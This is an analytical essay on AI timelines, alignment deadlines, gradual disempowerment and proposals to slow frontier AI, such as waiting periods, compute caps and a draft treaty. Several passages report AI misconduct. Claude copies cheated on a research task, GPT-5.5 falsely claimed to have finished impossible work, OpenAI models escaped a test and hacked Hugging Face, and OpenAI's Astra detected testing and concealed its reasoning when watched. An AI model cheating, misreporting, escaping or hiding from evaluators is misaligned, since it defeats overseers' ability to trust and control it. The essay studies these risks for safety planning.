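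Postponing AGI by three years while the research continues has the same effect as starting the research three years earlier. It would raise the chance that a seven-year programme starting in January 2027 finishes before AGI from about 50% to 78%. Only a much longer postponement would help a 20-year programme.

These figures are rough because they rely on attendees' midpoints. The figures for research that finishes in 2030 or 2033 are fairly reliable, since the median attendee gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The figure for 2036 is probably too low, because individual forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates. The calculation also uses AGI as the deadline, although a slow takeoff would leave more time before superintelligence.

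Evidence since the survey suggests the opposite. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, even one year of research starting in January 2027 could easily finish too late.

### Planning for an early arrival

Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive early may still have good reason to plan for that case. If AGI comes late, researchers can do much of the remaining work later, but if it comes early, only the work they do now will count. Fewer people will have had time to contribute if it comes early, so each person's work matters more. Early AGI will also resemble today's systems, which makes it easier to prepare for. If AGI doesn't arrive early, people can change their plans.

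Alignment work that helps only if AGI arrives early has to achieve more as early arrival becomes less likely. If the chance is 20%, such work is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good as work that helps only if AGI comes later.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much difference people can make in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought accepts that in the earliest case the risk of AI takeover is higher and fewer people will be working on it. But a later date gives the field time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. Researchers would also understand the problem better.

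Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because an early, fast takeoff makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. A person would therefore need to reduce the chance of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well manage this. Funders have a harder time, because new organisations take years to hire and train people.

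The note concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the most effect if AGI is two to ten years away, nearer two for direct research and nearer ten for funding. It also concludes that work on improving the future in other ways does the most good if AGI is more than ten years away. Forethought calls the note rough, and its numbers are judgements, but they are enough to show that neglectedness alone doesn't settle the matter.

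Planning only for early arrival is also risky, because some of the work that would help if AGI arrives later cannot wait. If everyone puts off ten-year projects until they are sure AGI is not close, the results will arrive ten years after that. In *Broad timelines*, Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he estimates that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Ord thinks people already working on AI safety may be neglecting long projects, while governments do too little to prepare for early arrival.

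### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help.

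These estimates are partly for different goals. Cutting the chance of disaster from 25% to 5% would reduce it greatly, but few people would call 5% very small. Someone could accept both Amodei's estimate for greatly reducing the risk and Lifland's for making it very small.

Amodei and Lifland still disagree, because Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and objects that the country's lead over China is far shorter than the research needs. A leading country might be able to slow down by itself if alignment needs one more year, but if it needs ten, the country would almost certainly lose its lead first unless its rivals agreed to slow down too.

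The disagreement about difficulty dates back to at least 2013. That year, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that chose its policies by trial and error and used them to modify itself. He thought that getting anything useful out of such a system might take another 50 years of research, and that it would scare him even then. In the same conversation, Amodei doubted that having parts nobody could fully understand necessarily made an AI dangerous. He expected a capable AI to understand the limitations of its own components.

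Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so there is no past project from which to estimate how long it takes. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight applies to alignment as well as to AI. If the remaining work is mostly grind, meaning finding and fixing faults in models, Amodei's year or two is plausible and more staff would help. If it needs new concepts, there is little basis for any number. Amodei's and Lifland's positions also suit their other commitments, since Amodei runs a company that competes to build these systems and Lifland's group advocates a pause.

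### Letting AI do the research

*N* might shrink if AI does most of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines one version of this plan.

1. Build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Use each generation of agents to gather evidence about whether the next is safe, while automating more of the research each time.
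3. Give the agents primary responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task.

The hope is that people will need to do most of the checking themselves only for the first generation of agents. As long as each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the older agents may find a way to align the newer ones.

There is some evidence that AI can do part of this work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak AI model trained a stronger one, much as people might have to train an AI smarter than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of improving existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

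The copies spent a combined 800 hours on the problem, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI is the better researcher, but it shows how many ideas a company can test cheaply. The copies' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

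Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the strong model give that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time and improved scores on several safety benchmarks, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Success was again defined by existing tests.

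Bowkis and colleagues think the difficulty lies in the tasks that have no such test. Researchers can't safely give a superintelligence the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. People are often wrong about such questions, so an AI that learns from human approval may learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice, even without deliberate deception. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

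Combining the evidence is another problem. If five tests each miss a scheming AI 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if the tests all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it in one case out of five. AI researchers that share training data and methods are especially likely to share mistakes, and they may produce too much research for people to trace how the results are connected.

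In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be a misaligned AI that a company has already deployed. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't, or they could break hard tasks into parts that people can check.

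Attendees at the February summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a plan or merely a prediction. In their memos, some treated it as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. AI may well end up doing most alignment research, but it will probably also do most research on making AI more capable. If humans alone would take seven years to build superintelligence and ten to solve alignment, and AI made both kinds of research five times as fast, superintelligence would arrive in about 17 months and alignment in 24, which is still too late.

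Using AI for alignment research counts as a plan only if it speeds up alignment more than everything else. A company could achieve this by reserving much of its AI labour for alignment. Without such a commitment, AI would probably speed up capabilities research more, because capabilities researchers can usually measure their progress with a benchmark, and AI learns best from clear scores.

### The order of arrival

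Differential technological development is the idea that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make them safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. For Friendly AI, this means the order in which alignment and superintelligence arrive matters more than the date of either. For example, a superintelligence built in 2030, two years after researchers learn how to align one, is safer than one built in 2060, two years before they learn how.

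Delay helps alignment research only if that research continues in the meantime. A ten-year ban on all AI research, including alignment research, would move back both the date of superintelligence and the date alignment is solved by ten years, leaving them in the same order. It might still give governments time to pass better laws. A ban only on developing more capable models would also let alignment researchers catch up, using existing models.

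The same idea changes how to judge research that advances both safety and capability. Some researchers defend their work by arguing that it helps alignment more than capability. The researcher who invented the 1,000-year example rejects this defence. A project might complete three years of parallel alignment work and bring AGI forward by one year. If the sequential work determines when alignment will be finished, the project leaves one year less for that work without making it finish any sooner.

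Amodei's argument about bacteria is a reason not to take this too far. If researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, some progress in capability had to come before useful alignment work. The best order may be to build models good enough to study, then solve alignment, and only then build a superintelligence. It is hard to tell whether a particular project supports or disrupts that order, because most of its effects on alignment are still to come, and researchers can easily persuade themselves that their own work helps.

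Every developer also has to have a reliable alignment method before it builds superintelligence. If the leading company waits for one but a rival six months behind does not, the rival could still build an unaligned superintelligence first.

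## What happens before superintelligence exists

People could lose the power to change the outcome years before superintelligence arrives, or keep it for a while afterwards, so the arrival date that alignment researchers usually treat as their deadline may be the wrong one. AI well short of superintelligence can also do serious harm, so some protections have to work long before anyone knows how to build a Friendly AI.

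### When the interim ends

The interim could end when superintelligence arrives, or when AI systems are visibly and firmly in charge of governments and armies. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that planners should care more about the point of no return than about either event. He defined this point as the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk from AI. The 2030 date he gave in November 2020 was for this point.

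He described three ways the point of no return could come before an AI takeover. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released and can't align, while rivals are about to finish their own and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI might take years to conquer the world, but nobody could prevent it. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down, even though capabilities are improving much faster than safety. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes public debate so tribal that no government takes the risk seriously. In the last two cases, the point of no return comes before superintelligence exists.

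Suppose the last realistic chance to stop a race passes in mid-2028, a company finishes an unaligned superintelligence in January 2029, and AI visibly takes charge in 2033. The interim, counted from the end of 2026, lasts 18 months, two years or more than six years, depending on which event ends it. A treaty that took effect in 2030 would be too late, even though it came three years before the takeover.

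Kokotajlo conceded that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If so, there is no single day to forecast, and any date chosen depends on how much lost influence someone considers too much.

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defined the point of no return more strictly, as the point when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to do so immediately, or AI might control too much of the government and economy for people to change course. A hopeless political situation would not meet this test if people could still switch the machines off, so Alexander's point will usually come later than Kokotajlo's.

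Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also estimated how long after AGI several other milestones would arrive. The table adds those intervals to his AGI dates.

| End of the interim | Adding his 25% figures | Adding his 50% figures | Adding his 75% figures |
|---|---|---|---|
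| AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 2028 | 2038 | 2055 |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2029 | 2044 | 2095 |
| Point of no return | 2030 | 2044 | 2095 |

The top row is closest to superintelligence as defined here. Alexander's middle figures put that milestone about six years before the point of no return, the reverse of the order Kokotajlo warned about. The sums are only a rough guide because percentiles don't add exactly. For example, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the point of no return follows within three years is only about 6% if the two are independent.

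These estimates also predate METR's report on Anthropic. Alexander mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his dates earlier, so the same approach would presumably give earlier dates now.

### The gap between capability and use

Alexander's "diffusion gap" is the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. With his middle estimates, AI could do most knowledge work in 2034 but would not do half of it until 2044.

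Alexander started from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. AGI might shorten the gap further by handling the technical side of its own installation and training the staff. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer gap, though he notes that it has delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

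He expects the step from AGI to AI that surpasses the top geniuses to take about four years, less than half his median estimate of how long AGI will take to spread. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI therefore exists before AGI has finished spreading. A government that waited for mass unemployment before preparing for superintelligence could easily be too late.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put even more weight on slow adoption. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, for instance, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. They want researchers to ask next how to speed up testing without making it less safe. Two of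 them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They are also less convinced than the AI Futures Project that AI is close to automating research. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They still take recursive self-improvement seriously, so they keep repeating the test with newer models.

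Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and keeping dangerous ones from people who would misuse them will be enough. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

Slow adoption probably delays AI's benefits more than its harms, since a new medicine needs a regulator's approval and a criminal using AI does not. A long gap between the development of advanced AI and its widespread use could therefore bring many of its dangers and few of its benefits, which strengthens the case for resilience. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to hold back an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

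### Misuse and escaped agents

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argued that specialised software, well below the level of superintelligence, could help dangerous biotechnology advance and spread, and that a single capable fanatic might then kill so many people that superintelligence would be irrelevant to humanity's future. It also concluded that such software could reduce the threat from superintelligence, because the more likely biotechnology is to destroy civilisation first, the less risk is left for superintelligence to add. The total risk still rises, however, because of the greater danger from biotechnology.

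In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) listed similar dangers from systems just short of AGI. They might control vast swarms of drones, disrupt politics, spread the ability to make new biological weapons, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. He thought that if death rates changed sharply around the time AGI became possible, they would more likely rise than fall. Even an excellent new medicine would have to pass trials and would then take years to reach most of the world.

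AI systems can also cause damage that nobody intended. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An AI system can do this kind of damage before it has any customers, so slow adoption does not protect against it.

Early harm from AI could make later dangers harder to manage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argued that AI could start to overwhelm existing institutions without surpassing people, and that people will need those institutions to deal with later dangers. A government struggling with cyberattacks and an unemployment crisis would have less attention for a treaty on superintelligence. But harm can also prompt governments to act, as it did in California in September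 2026.

### Obedient AI and concentrated power

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants would not escape its owner's control, but it could give that owner too much power. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a warning Kokotajlo posted in September 2026. If companies do learn to control superintelligence, he wrote, they will have created the most intense concentration of power in history, with the machines obeying "a tiny handful of people". Attendees at the February summit wanted more work on this danger than on any other.

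AI could weaken people's power over their rulers before superintelligence exists. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Those people can refuse an order, stage a coup or stand aside while someone else does. AI soldiers, police and censors would remove that check even if they did these jobs only about as well as people do.

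By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using an unreleased model, a mild commercial example of exclusive access to advanced AI. This is far from political power, but a company that kept its best AI to itself could pull further ahead of its competitors and of the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and less visibly because these systems can't run without human work.

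Payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies supply what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

Competition can push people to hand decisions over to AI even if no AI rebels. A company that requires human approval for every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide more quickly. Workers and employers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, which leaves people even less able to compete. Countries face the same pressure from their military and economic rivals.

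States might change in a similar way. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have the same freedom to ignore people. It would also have less to fear from protests if AI could predict and stop them.

Some obvious remedies would create other problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes.

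Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could be easy to miss. If human incomes grew by 3% a year in an economy growing by 30%, people would be 80% richer after 20 years, but their share of all income would have fallen by 99%.

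People can hand over work to AI agents quickly. Agents used by OpenAI's research staff did 11 times as much work in October 2026 as in May, though people still supplied most of the main ideas.

Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability, though one that needs serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think institutions have served people's interests only because they depended on people. Laws and professional rules could slow the replacement of human workers for years, but they would eventually give way if every company and country that held back kept losing ground to competitors.

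Steady AI progress is another doubtful assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies it as common to scenarios of this kind, in which people lose influence while AI keeps improving. Chip factories and data centres need political order, and AI companies need customers with money. If most people lost their income, society might stop producing better AI before the loss of control became permanent.

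Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the change early by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the change.

### What a longer interim costs and saves

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which come from remaining in a situation, from step or transition risks, which come from moving into a new one. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, which are a state risk because one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Building the first superintelligence is a transition risk, so waiting doesn't increase it.

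Misuse of AI behaves like a state risk, meaning one that accumulates the longer a situation lasts. If 10,000 people could each cause a catastrophe with AI's help, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1%. That adds up to about 7% over seven years and 18% over twenty. Gradual disempowerment also gets worse with time.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how delaying superintelligence by a year would change total existential risk. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to remove that risk, reducing it by one percentage point a year. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters add up to about 0.3% per century,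 or 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

That comparison leaves out new technologies other than AI. Ord put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers this century at roughly 8%. Spread evenly over the century, this adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk a year, still less than a tenth of the risk that delay removes. But the amount removed is a guess, and if alignment research removed only a few hundredths of a point a year, waiting would increase the total risk.

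Waiting also has a downside. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and might have 1,400 with it. For their sake, a chance *x* of killing everyone is then worth taking if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

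This sum compares launching now with never launching. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* chooses a launch date by comparing how fast the launch is getting safer with the background risk of waiting. If the launch risk falls at a rate *k* and the background risk each year is *b*, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches *b* / (*b* + *k*). The table applies this rule to several background risks, with the launch risk starting at 50% and falling by about 10% a year.

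| What waiting puts at risk | Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, counting only McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 0.03% | 74 |
| Humanity's survival, in the model's own example | 0.1% | 1% | 39 |
| A typical living person's survival, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 |
| A typical living person's survival, at Bostrom's assumed death rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 |

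Bostrom gets his rate by spreading those 40 remaining years evenly, so that one person in 40 dies each year. That would be about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. The rate therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait, though people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

The choice of whose interests to count matters more than any of these details. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would give far more weight to humanity's survival and accept a much longer wait. Bostrom's fuller models allow for faster safety progress once researchers can study a finished AGI. In those models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

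In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

People in charge of an AI project may also use a different background risk from everyone else. Under the same formula, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a war should launch once the risk from launching falls to 9%. If researchers published a safety technique that cut that risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, even though waiting until the risk fell to 1% might be better for humanity. Progress on alignment can therefore make the world less safe by bringing the launch forward.

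### Which of these problems Friendly AI solves

Friendly AI addresses the transition risk, the danger that a superintelligence has goals that are bad for people. Its supporters also hoped that a friendly superintelligence would deal with the state risks. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted one built before nanotechnology for this reason. McAleese calls the idea of facing AI first a reordering strategy, and notes that its main drawback is that it leaves less time to solve alignment.

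A Friendly AI can do nothing about misuse or about agents that escape from tests until it exists. Alignment research on present-day systems can help with escaping agents, because an AI that pursued the goals its developers intended would not break into other companies' computers. This research helps less against misuse, because an AI that does what its user wants will also help a murderer unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

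A superintelligence that served a dictator would not be Friendly. Better alignment could still worsen the danger of concentrated power, because the dictator could rely on the machine more.

Gradual disempowerment, in which the economy and the state stop responding to people, could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended. A Friendly superintelligence might be able to give people their influence back, but by then the companies and governments able to build one might be those that needed people least.

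*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that people should prepare only for alignment, since an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems later. This is reasonable for problems that arise after superintelligence exists and that its owners want to solve. But a superintelligence built later would come too late for the victims of an attack in 2027. The objection also fails for any problem that determines who controls the superintelligence, because whoever gains control may not want to give it up.

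## Proposals to lengthen the interim

A longer interim is worth its drawbacks only if people use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. By December 2026, proposals for gaining time ranged from a 14-day wait inside one company to a worldwide halt that could last decades. The milder ones are forms of pacing, which slows the development of the most capable AI without stopping it.

| Proposal | Who acts | What stops | How others would check |
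|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measures | Anthropic | One large training run, for at least six weeks; use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Legal waiting period | Congress and a regulator | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Evaluators, plus compulsory tests and audits |
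| Cap on research computing power | Governments | AI research that needs more computing power than the cap allows | Tracking chips and what they run |
| Plan A | The US and China, then most other countries | All new models at first, then any model beyond top human experts | Public AI research and agreed verification |
| Draft treaty | The US and China, then every country they can persuade | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and intelligence agencies |

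### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei first argued for pacing AI development in September 2026. His view had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that misbehaved in the same way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals.

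1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

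On 30 November he turned this into five principles for American law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the companies. Evaluators would have a right to access. Regulators could block a model whose safety and security did not match its capabilities. The remaining principle is the waiting period, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could extend it.

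Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI to write code and filter data, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop much ordinary work. A waiting period before each new model helps make its successor would allow that work to continue and give people time to study the model.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for research on safety and security. It also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, when the model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by then. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more.

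### How much delay a wait produces

Lifland published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model the day after Amodei's essay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself.

| Wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
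| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The total delay differs from the length of a single wait for two reasons. Every new model has its own wait, so the delays add up. But research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays progress by much less than its full length.

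Suppose each new model lets a company do research 20% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose ten days. Over twelve models they lose 120 days. If all research stopped during each wait, they would lose 720 days. TED-AI is delayed more than the Superhuman AI Researcher because it comes after more waits.

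In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a cruder estimate of how much time the 14-day rule would add. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that all progress would halt during each wait. This gives 84 days, which he considered generous to Amodei and still hopelessly short. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

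Anthropic's six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay happens once, and the company's other research goes on.

All these estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. The figures for 14 days assume that the rule lasts throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. Lifland's numbers are also medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's numbers are not an independent check because they come from the same group's model.

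Uncertainty about the underlying date is larger than any of these delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) takes a model derived from the AI Futures Project's and assumes that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a good experimental score reflects anything of real value. This one change moves the arrival of TED-AI back 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. In their model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months for every AI model, which a regulator with the power to extend the period could order. A shorter wait may still be useful, because two months of study might reveal that a model was deceptive before it had shaped its successor.

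### Caps on computing power

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than follow Amodei's plan to block models that pass a capability threshold but lack matching safeguards. He agrees, however, that governments should have the power to block such models.

Blocking a model on safety grounds requires a test that shows whether it is safe. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A cap on computing power is easier to enforce, because an inspector has to find out only how many chips a company is using and for what.

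Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. Halving a company's research computing power slows its software progress by about 27% if its labour stays the same. If AI systems do the labour and run on the same chips, halving the computing power also halves the labour, and progress slows by half. A cap would therefore slow a company more as it automated more of its research.

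Some policy researchers would hold such measures in reserve. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose deciding now at what point automated AI research would become severely risky. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think their preferred approach requires preparation, including technology that lets countries verify an agreement without trusting each other.

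### Plan A

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also called in November for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

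The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how such a deal might work. It calls this course Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the stages.

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. People can keep using existing ones.
2. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
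3. From 2030 to 2035 AI advances in steps, but no further than the level of top human experts.
4. From 2035 to 2039 the limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to verify that they have succeeded.
5. From 2040 governments relax the limit and allow superintelligence.

Participants in the plan would make all AI research public, so every country could see what the others were doing and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which takes its name from nuclear deterrence and targets computing hardware.

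In July 2026, the scenario assumed that without a deal, AI research would be fully automated in 2030, so an agreement in 2029 came just in time. By November, the group that wrote it expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The group had always wanted a deal before 2029 and chose that year because the story needed a date, but the new forecast leaves much less time to negotiate.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The people who proposed the plan would partly agree, since they don't expect governments to adopt it. They argue that writing out a plan step by step exposes flaws that a shorter proposal would hide, and they ask critics to compare theirs with other actual plans.

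### The draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI want to stop earlier and for longer. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out a much fuller version, to be led by an executive council of the United States and China.

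The treaty would sort training runs by the total number of computing operations they use.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty would set a strict upper limit on training compute, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much as the treaty would allow. Existing models would remain available.

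To enforce the limits, member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect the buildings that house them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a prohibited run.

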